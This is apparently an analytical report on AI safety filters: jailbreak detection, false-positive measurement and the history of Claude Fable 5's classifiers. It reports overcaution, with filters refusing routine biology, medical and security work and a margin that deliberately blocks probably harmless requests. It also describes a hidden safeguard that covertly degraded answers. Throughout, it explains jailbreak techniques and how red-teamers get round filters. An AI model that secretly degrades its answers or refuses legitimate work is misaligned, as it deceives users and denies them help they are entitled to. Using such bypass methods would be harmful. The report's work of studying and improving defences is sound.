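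After retraining, the classifier's false-positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had become more likely to block advanced biology in general. If so, part of the drop in successful attacks may have come from this broader blocking rather than from recognizing the attacks. The company expects that training on harmless examples of advanced biology would fix much of the problem.

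Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic therefore allows one to ten days for such adjustments, and weeks or months for attacks that require a new design. Its response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well the jailbreak works, what the fix would cost and how many legitimate users it would affect.

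The report also gives a target for judging that speed. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. To meet that target, a new jailbreak could appear only once every 25 to 50 days if each one stayed usable for five days, or once every 50 to 100 days if each stayed usable for ten. Retraining takes only 40 minutes, a tiny part of the total, while noticing the attack and safely releasing the new filter take much longer.

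Anthropic has not published a list of the attacks it has blocked in this way, so it is hard to tell how often it uses proliferation on live systems. When it announced these safeguards, it said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and would need to improve its defences quickly. It has since said that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 may also change as it learns from how they behave in use. OpenAI also seems to keep attacks for reuse, since its test set for the biology monitor on ChatGPT agent included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version.

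### Families the filter has never seen

The results so far mostly concern attacks related to ones in the training data. To test a detector on new kinds of attack, researchers remove a whole attack family from training, test the detector on that family alone, and repeat this for each family. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) calls the result the "deployment-relevant number", because a random split puts every kind of attack in both the training and the test data. It also holds back harmless sessions from the same computers as the held-out attacks, so that a detector can't succeed by learning to recognize a computer.

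Whether a detector catches a new attack depends on how much that attack has in common with those it was trained on. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two older open models. A detector trained on one computer-optimized attack against the model also recognized another attack of that type. Two attacks written in fluent, persuasive language also resembled each other. But the detector failed on a type missing from its training data, so the developer had to add examples of that type. Retraining took less than a couple of seconds because the detector was very simple.

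A detector can appear to generalize almost perfectly to new attacks when every attacker has the same goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to make an assistant reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. Its detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, averaged over four families, with no false positives. These families differed only in how they disguised the same goal, whereas jailbreaks in general have different goals. Each test also contained only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongly flagged exchanges per million.

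Sharma and colleagues ran a broader test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose disguises were absent from the training data. Some were entirely new, and others were designed to beat filtered systems. The guarded assistant blocked 95% of them. Unexpectedly, the output classifier did better on these attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that this was because the disguises were new to the input classifier but didn't necessarily produce unusual replies, and because the attacks tended to damage the replies, which made them look more suspicious. The result is therefore better evidence for checking replies than for a classifier's ability to recognize a new disguise in a prompt.

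Detectors that read only the prompt or the model's response to it often do much worse on new material, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with their simple probes. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another. One had a mean false-positive rate of 47% and missed 17% of harmful prompts. For the other, the figures were 33% and 26%. Neither would be usable as a filter without further training.

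Another approach is to train a detector without examples of particular attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for such a detector, across five attacks on three models that read images. That is a strong result, but AUROC doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch if it could flag only one harmless request in a thousand.

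Real attacks don't arrive in separate families. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries by date, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a fixed detector missed 4% over the whole period, while one retrained weekly on its own labels missed 0.3%. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version of the detector to recognize most of the next week's attacks and be retrained on them.

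This can't work for an attack that the detector doesn't recognize at all, because the detector will label the attack harmless and train on that mistake. The study also left out automated and multi-turn attacks, and it assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. People who are paid to beat a particular filter may change their methods much faster.

Piet and colleagues tried a method similar to proliferation to detect completely new attacks, rather than to create training examples. Their system takes a suspicious prompt, separates the disguise from the request, and combines the disguise with other questions known to be harmful. If a model answers those questions, the disguise is probably a universal jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the detector that retrained every week missed 0.2%. But it found some computer-optimized attacks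 of a kind absent from the training data. The researchers recommend using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then supply the first example for proliferation.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for new attacks in a series of prompts instead of judging each prompt separately. For every known attack method, the system calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual for that method as the new prompt. A low p-value means the prompt fits the method poorly. The system converts each p-value to −log p, averages the results for each method over the last ten prompts and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the known method that fits best. It raises an alarm if this lowest average exceeds a threshold three times in a row.

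Suppose there are three known methods and their p-values stay at 0.02, 0.4 and 0.01. The averages are 3.9, 0.9 and 4.6. The lowest is 0.9, so the second method explains the prompts well and the system raises no alarm. If all three p-values were 0.02, the lowest average would be 3.9, and the system would probably flag the prompts as something new.

This version detected 46% of the unseen attack methods, and another version that uses the whole history detected 65%. After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the series. Adding it to existing filters escalated another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. But Qian and colleagues assume that the series consists entirely of attacks. An ordinary user's questions don't match any known attack method either, so a developer would first have to pick out the accounts that are probably attacking the assistant.

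## How often does the filter stop harmless users, and how is that measured?

When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variants of known attacks, its false-positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose to 21.5%. The company's live filters stop less than 0.1% of traffic. These figures are compatible because the first is the share of harmless test questions that were wrongly flagged, while the second is the share of all live traffic that is stopped.

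### Three measures and the labels they need

The flag rate on live traffic is the easiest measure to get, because the developer only has to count the exchanges the filter stops, without labeling them. But the count includes attackers as well as harmless users, so the flag rate can rise because the filter is stopping more harmless users or because more people are attacking it.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, so someone has to decide which exchanges were harmless. Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so the developer only needs to label a sample of the flagged exchanges. If a filter flags 0.05% of traffic and reviewers find that 80% of the sampled flags were mistakes, the false-positive rate is about 0.04%. Even without reviewers, the flag rate gives an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate, because mistaken flags can't outnumber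 all flags.

A developer can instead run the filter on a collection of harmless exchanges, but the collection has to be large and very accurately labelled. At a true rate of 0.05%, 10,000 harmless exchanges would produce about five false flags, and a count of five is compatible with any rate from 0.016% to 0.12%. Labelling errors can distort the measured rate even more. If 20 harmful exchanges were mislabelled as harmless and the filter caught them all, the measured rate would be 0.25%, five times the true one. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) therefore calls it "unworkable" to have a labelling error higher than the false-positive rate a developer is aiming for.

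The third measure is the refusal rate on a public test set. Any labels come with the set, and anyone with access to the filter can repeat the test. But the result depends on which prompts the set contains. WildChat consists of ordinary chats, while XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A filter could refuse 0.1% of the WildChat prompts and 10% of the harmless XSTest prompts. If researchers test a complete assistant, the rate also includes the model's own refusals.

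Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and in different places they call this a refusal rate, a flag rate and a false-positive rate. Strictly, it is a flag rate, because a few of the flagged chats may be harmful.

### Live refusal rates for four designs

Cunningham and colleagues also report how much production traffic each of Anthropic's designs refused:

| Design | Setting on WildChat | Live refusal rate | Stopped per million |
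|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-tier cascade | 0.1% (second tier alone) | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system, with a probe | not stated | 0.050% | 500 |

The first three designs had the same setting on WildChat, but their live rates differ by a factor of two. A public test set is a fair way to calibrate classifiers before comparing them, but it predicts their live rates only roughly.

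In a study by Anthropic, a newer filter flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic, while a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073%, so refusals fell by about a third. The best-known claim is that they fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop of nearly nine tenths, but those numbers come from different studies. The 0.38% is Sharma and colleagues' estimate of extra refusals on a different model, from a small sample and with rules that covered only chemical weapons. The newer filter's rules also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons.

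The final system also refuses 140 more exchanges per million than the two-tier cascade that preceded it, an increase of almost 40%. The probe may be responsible, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did and its score counts towards the final decision. But the traffic came from different periods and probably from different models, so the users may have changed too. The paper is also unclear about when Anthropic took the measurements. Its main text says the final rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, while a caption says the rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. If the difference is real, the eightfold saving in compute came with somewhat more refusals.

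None of the four figures is a false-positive rate. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the final system caught every harmful one, 100 of its 500 stops per million exchanges would be correct and 400 would be mistakes.

### From one exchange to a whole session

A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but people send many messages, and an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each exchange has the same independent chance of being stopped, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 is

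1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 4.9%

| Flag rate per exchange | 20 exchanges | 100 exchanges | 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 30% |
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.38% | 7.3% | 32% | 98% |

Real flags aren't independent. An exchange classifier reads the earlier conversation along with each new message, so whatever triggered one flag is still there when the user tries again. Flags also depend on what people ask about, so someone who uses an assistant for recipes and holiday plans may never see one, while a virologist may see one every day.

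Suppose that 1% of users are biologists, and that the filter flags 4% of their exchanges and 0.01% of everyone else's. If all users are equally active, the average flag rate is still 0.05%. But in a session of 100 exchanges, a biologist has a 98% chance of at least one flag, and anyone else has a 1% chance. Only about 2% of all sessions contain a flag, compared with 4.9% if every exchange had the same 0.05% chance of being flagged, because the same number of flags falls on far fewer people. The average would look acceptable to the developer even though the product had become almost useless for biologists.

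### Biologists, doctors and security engineers

No developer has published live flag rates by profession, but tests on specialist questions suggest the differences are large. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might do. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across the 16 combinations of model and agent software.

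In most combinations, the provider's filter caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for instance, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%, which is about 7% of the tasks that reached the model.

Stricter filters were no better at telling hazardous tasks from routine ones. The researchers also wrote 46 tasks with a real hazard concealed in the attached data, and nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were mostly reacting to words such as "pathogen". However, they chose routine tasks that contain such words, and they say these tasks are not "perfectly safe". The refusal rates therefore measure how strict a filter is on borderline biology and shouldn't be read as false-positive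 rates.

Results on medical questions are similar. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in the American medical licensing exam, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.4%. Most of Fable 5's refusals concerned basic science. The published shares imply that it refused about 30% of questions from the exam's first, preclinical step and about 3% of the others.

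On RareBench, where the model suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases. When the researchers asked again in more neutral words, it still refused 90.7% of those cases. The refusal rate was 99.7% for a collection made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders, but 48.8% for another in which the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper reports these two rates for the original wording, but they match its other figures only if they come from the second attempt. Most of the refusals contained no text, which is consistent with a separate filter but doesn't prove that one caused them.

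In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers use much the same vocabulary. According to *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3% of those for help analysing malware. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused users more often when those users said they had permission, perhaps because attackers often claim the same. These refusals came from the models' own training, but a classifier trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistake.

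AI companies now advertise lower rates of false refusal with each new model. *RefusalBench* (2026) points out that, for scientific work, these claims rest on "no shared evidence base". A developer could help by publishing its flag rate for each field, which would require only a topic classifier and no harm labels.

### What outsiders have measured

Outside researchers can't measure how often Anthropic's or OpenAI's live filters stop ordinary users, because they have no access to real traffic. They can send test prompts through those filters, as Wintermute and colleagues did, or run published guard models, which are classifiers of the same general kind. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 510 harmless prompts, mostly from ordinary conversations. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*,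 tested 18, using safe prompts from WildChat. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports results on XSTest for its own model, Arbiter. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the assistant will read.

| Harmless prompts | Guard model | Wrongly flagged |
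|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Ten models | 0.6% to 35.9% |
| WildChat | PolyGuard-8B | 9.1% |
| XSTest | Arbiter | 4.8% |
| XSTest | Jev, single threshold | 9.6% |
| NotInject, one trigger word | Granite Guardian | 1.8% |
| NotInject, three trigger words | Granite Guardian | 10.6% |

The Jev figure is slightly lower than the 10.8% of safe prompts refused in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, because the assistant itself refused three of the 27 unanswered prompts. Such small differences mean little when the test sets are this small. Judging from its percentages, NotInject has about 113 prompts at each level, so Granite Guardian's rise from 1.8% to 10.6% is an increase from two prompts to twelve.

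A low false-alarm rate can also mean that the filter is weak. In Young's test, the model that wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless prompts caught 4.5% of harmful ones, while Qwen3Guard-8B wrongly flagged 8.8% and caught 82%. (Young's text gives lower error rates for some models than the results table, perhaps because the table counts unreadable outputs as errors.) *Poly-Guard* (2025) likewise reports that guard models often miss harmful text in exchange for fewer false alarms.

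PolyGuard-8B had the best balance of errors on prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, but it still missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones, or about one in eleven. Its F1 score of 91% doesn't show how often it would stop harmless users. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately because a false block and a missed violation have different consequences.

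PolyGuard's 9.1% is also about 90 times the 0.1% that Anthropic's classifiers flagged on WildChat. Much of the gap arises because Anthropic chose its thresholds to produce the 0.1% and looked only for requests for help with a few kinds of weapon, whereas PolyGuard has to recognize many kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues also relied mainly on three language models to label the prompts, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

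### A nuclear classifier in tests and in use

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. After a year of testing Claude, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic couldn't show the agency its users' conversations, and the agency couldn't share classified information, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts.

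The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flags almost 4% of harmless prompts on average could, by chance, flag none of those 80. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

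Axios first reported, in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, that the remaining 5.2% were harmless conversations labelled harmful, then corrected this to harmful conversations labelled harmless.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, and it flagged harmless conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier mistook some conversations about the news for attempts at misuse. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while many real conversations fell in between. A news event can also lead thousands of people to ask about the same subject at once, so a false-positive rate measured in a quiet month may not hold the next month.

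A second step corrected these mistakes by having Anthropic's software review flagged conversations in groups, which made it clear that people were discussing current events. The classifier also caught test attacks by Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic, but has not published a false-positive rate for that traffic.

### What each remedy gives up

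Besides raising the threshold, which lets more harm through, a developer can choose among remedies with different costs:

| Remedy | What a wrongly flagged user gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger second tier | Usually the normal answer | Compute, and any attack that the second tier wrongly clears |
| Training on hard harmless examples | Fewer flags after the next update | Experts' time, and perhaps some recall |
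| Fallback | A weaker answer | Safety, if the weaker model can still help an attacker |
| Verified access | Few blocks or none, once approved | Applicants' time and privacy, and protection against misuse of approved accounts |
| Appeals | A correction some time later | Reviewers' time, and the privacy of the conversation |

A stronger second tier is attractive because that tier runs on so little traffic. The current one accounts for nearly all of the roughly 1% of extra compute that Anthropic's final system would need on Claude Opus 4.0, so doubling its compute would bring the total to about 2%. A stronger tier helps only if it doesn't repeat the first tier's mistakes. The review of nuclear conversations succeeded because it used information the classifier lacked about what other people were asking at the time. But it covered conversations in groups, and a live filter has to assess one reply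 while the user waits.

Training on harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones addresses the cause more directly. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution for the biological weapons classifier has a separate category for permissible requests close to the forbidden subject. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating more data at this boundary. However, the classifier may learn to recognize the style of the harmless examples instead of what makes them harmless. If most of them look like exam questions, it may start to allow anything phrased as one, including an attacker's request. Developers who train on prompts like those in XSTest will also improve their XSTest score, whether or not real users notice a difference.

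Fallback to a weaker model reduces the harm of wrongly blocking a request, but not how often it happens. It helps users who need any reasonable answer more than specialists who pay for the stronger model because the weaker one can't do the job. It also has to work wherever people use the model. Okonkwo and colleagues used Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer API, and none of their 1,945 refused requests showed any sign of having gone to another model.

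Verified access is the only one of these remedies designed for the users the filter hinders most. Anthropic manually reviews whether a user's organization is legitimate, how well it protects information and whether it has followed the company's policies. It lets the users it approves work without the classifiers' restrictions, but continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on. Because the evidence of who they are comes from outside the conversation, this also avoids the problem found in cybersecurity, where users who said they had permission were refused more often. But a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have no institution that can satisfy the checks.

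Anyone can appeal, and each successful appeal gives the developer a labelled harmless example that its classifier got wrong. Appeals don't provide a false-positive rate, because most people whose reply is blocked will rephrase the question or give up. Attackers can appeal too, and a detailed explanation of a decision would show them what the filter allows and what it blocks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would collect user feedback on false positives and use offline monitoring to estimate how common they were, but it gave no figures.

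In the earlier example, halving every false-positive rate would bring the average down from 0.05% to 0.025%, but a biologist would still have an 87% chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 exchanges. General improvements of that size make little difference to people who trigger the filter every day, so a developer that wants to keep them as users also needs verified access or training data from their field.

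## What happened when the filters on Claude Fable 5 were changed?

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 and its direct successor four times. It widened them in some places, narrowed them in others and publicly explained each change. This makes Fable 5 the best-documented public case of a developer adjusting a live filter, although almost all the figures come from Anthropic.

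### A deliberately broad filter at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of vetted partners, mainly organizations that defend important software, could use Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5 behind new classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

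When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Developers who used the API got this fallback only if they set it up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models explains that by default the API blocks the request and returns a reason. That is probably why Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of a fallback in their tests.

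Like Anthropic's production cascade for weapons, the cybersecurity filter has two tiers, a probe and a separate classifier. To train it, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in browser software, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs. On average, it flagged a run only after 27 turns, perhaps because the early steps look like ordinary debugging.

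The biology filter was much cruder and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer certain that this was enough, since the new model might help well-equipped groups with dangerous research. It wanted to release the model quickly, so it used the broad filter and promised to narrow it later.

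Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. How strict that is depends on session length, which the company didn't give. If flags were independent, a rate of 5% would mean about one flag per 2,000 exchanges if sessions had 100 exchanges, but about one per 200 if they had ten. The average is also a poor guide to how often the classifiers trigger for people who often ask about biology or medicine, as Okonkwo and colleagues' refusal rates show.

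The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes complaints on GitHub and social media about flags on harmless prompts, including a plain greeting, and on the first message of a conversation. These are anecdotes from a minor outlet, and they don't contradict the figure of under 5% of sessions. One possible explanation is that the classifier reads the model's whole context, which in a coding tool can include project files and instructions that the user didn't type.

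The broad filter made misuse harder. Anthropic's automated red-teamer completed 5% of its short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. The launch announcement also cites a public bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though Anthropic explains in the system card that testers spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar filter. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew about 2,000 attempts and produced no jailbreaks.

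The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, did better. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. The institute called these results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreaking took.

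### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models, such as help designing the systems that train them. The company was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks but have weaker protection.

Anthropic hid this safeguard from users. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but the system would make the answer less useful. It could change the prompt, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the system card passage that described this, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both quoted the original.

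Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the passage "appalling". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics were especially worried that the secrecy would harm academic research.

Anthropic hid the safeguard partly to limit false positives, according to the company's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

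This has some merit, because an attacker can see from every visible block that the filter has detected the attempt, and can then reword it and try again. To withstand that, the filter has to catch many rewordings, and it will catch some harmless requests along with them. Anthropic's automated red-teamer works this way, returning to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the filter blocks it. Participants in the bug bounty couldn't do this, which Anthropic lists as one reason for caution about the bounty's results.

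But secrecy also hides the filter's mistakes. A student whose harmless request triggers the safeguard gets a poor answer and may blame the model or their own code. The student has no reason to complain or try another model, so the developer doesn't get the reports that would reveal a false positive. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim that there were very few false positives. A well-funded rival could also have detected the safeguard by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's, so secrecy would have been least effective against the companies Anthropic was most worried about.

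Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which is consistent with its own argument. It gave no figures for either version. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

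### The suspension and the July classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these events.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine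 defensive work, which the filter had been blocking as a precaution.

It nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

That figure covers one technique, and Peng and colleagues' retrained filter did worse on modified attacks than on known ones. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, whether it tried modified versions, or how it generated the training data.

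Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement includes no data or direct statement from CAISI. By contrast, Anthropic's system card quotes the British institute at length, including its account of the jailbreak it found within hours. Both assessments could be right, since experts can break a filter in a few days even if it is much stronger than any other. Anthropic expected the filter to withstand top red-teamers for several days.

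Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. By the company's account, it accepted more false positives to block something that weaker models would do for anyone. The benefit was mostly political, because Anthropic needed to end a suspension that affected every user.

### The safety margin

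Anthropic attributes the extra blocking to what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it believes are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories into which it sorts cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
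|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response | Allow |

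The safety margin covers much of the third category and part of the fourth. Anthropic sets its size largely by choosing a threshold. Suppose a classifier gives a plain request for an exploit a raw score of 4 and a debugging question about memory errors a score of −1. With a threshold of 0, the filter blocks the first and allows the second. To get the exploit request through, an attacker has to disguise it in a way that lowers its score by more than 4. If Anthropic moves the threshold to −2, the disguise has to lower the score by more than 6, but the filter also blocks the debugging question.

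This also explains why Anthropic wasn't very alarmed by the Amazon report. A weak disguise may get a request past the filter only if the request already scored close to the threshold, and those requests are mostly harmless. The margin gives less protection against a disguise the classifier doesn't recognize at all, because the score may fall far below any threshold the developer could tolerate.

The margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. If the filter blocks a user who is scanning a public system, the request was probably harmless, but Anthropic intended the filter to block it. Anthropic's later system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Under this definition, a company can lower its false-positive rate by changing which uses it intends to block, even if the filter still blocks all the same requests.

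### Grading a jailbreak

The suspension also exposed a disagreement over the Amazon finding, which Anthropic considered minor but the government treated as grounds for export controls. Anthropic therefore began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

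Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to get from the technique to a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

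The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique produced nothing that weaker models couldn't produce, so it would presumably be CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would count as CJS-0.

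Measuring a jailbreak's severity against available tools keeps developers from spending time on jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. But those tools include other companies' models. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak scores as less severe on everyone else's models, although the total danger has grown. Scoring also requires judgement, and the first person to score a jailbreak will often work for the company whose filter it bypassed. Anthropic has opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks, and it promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe kind. It calls the framework an early draft and has asked for criticism.

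### The August biology update

The biology filter took longer to change. On August 7, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

The company did this by retraining the classifier rather than only moving a threshold. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses that the filter should allow. It asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful biology and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

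Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and plans to serve people who do that work through verified access.

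The 85% reduction comes from Anthropic's own tests across its products. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the number from Anthropic's announcement, so it isn't a second measurement. The figure is plausible because the original filter blocked almost every question about biology, and nearly all of those must have been harmless. It covers all fallbacks, including justified ones. If 5 of every 100 old fallbacks were justified and the new filter kept all 5, mistaken fallbacks fell from 95 to 10, or by 89%.

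Anthropic published no figure for the harmful requests that the new classifier misses, so the 85% drop in fallbacks has two possible explanations. Retraining may have taught the classifier to distinguish a patient's question from a weapons developer's, in which case it could catch as much as before. Or it may have made the classifier more lenient overall, so that more dangerous requests get through. Anthropic's account supports the first explanation, and rewriting the constitution is a sensible way to teach that distinction. But the company used the word "generally" when describing its check, so the classifier may now miss some harmful requests that it used to catch.

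### Allowing vulnerability discovery in Fable 5.1

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and relaxed the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says that anyone may now use it to find vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers, unlike defenders, usually don't have the source code. It also still blocks exploit development.

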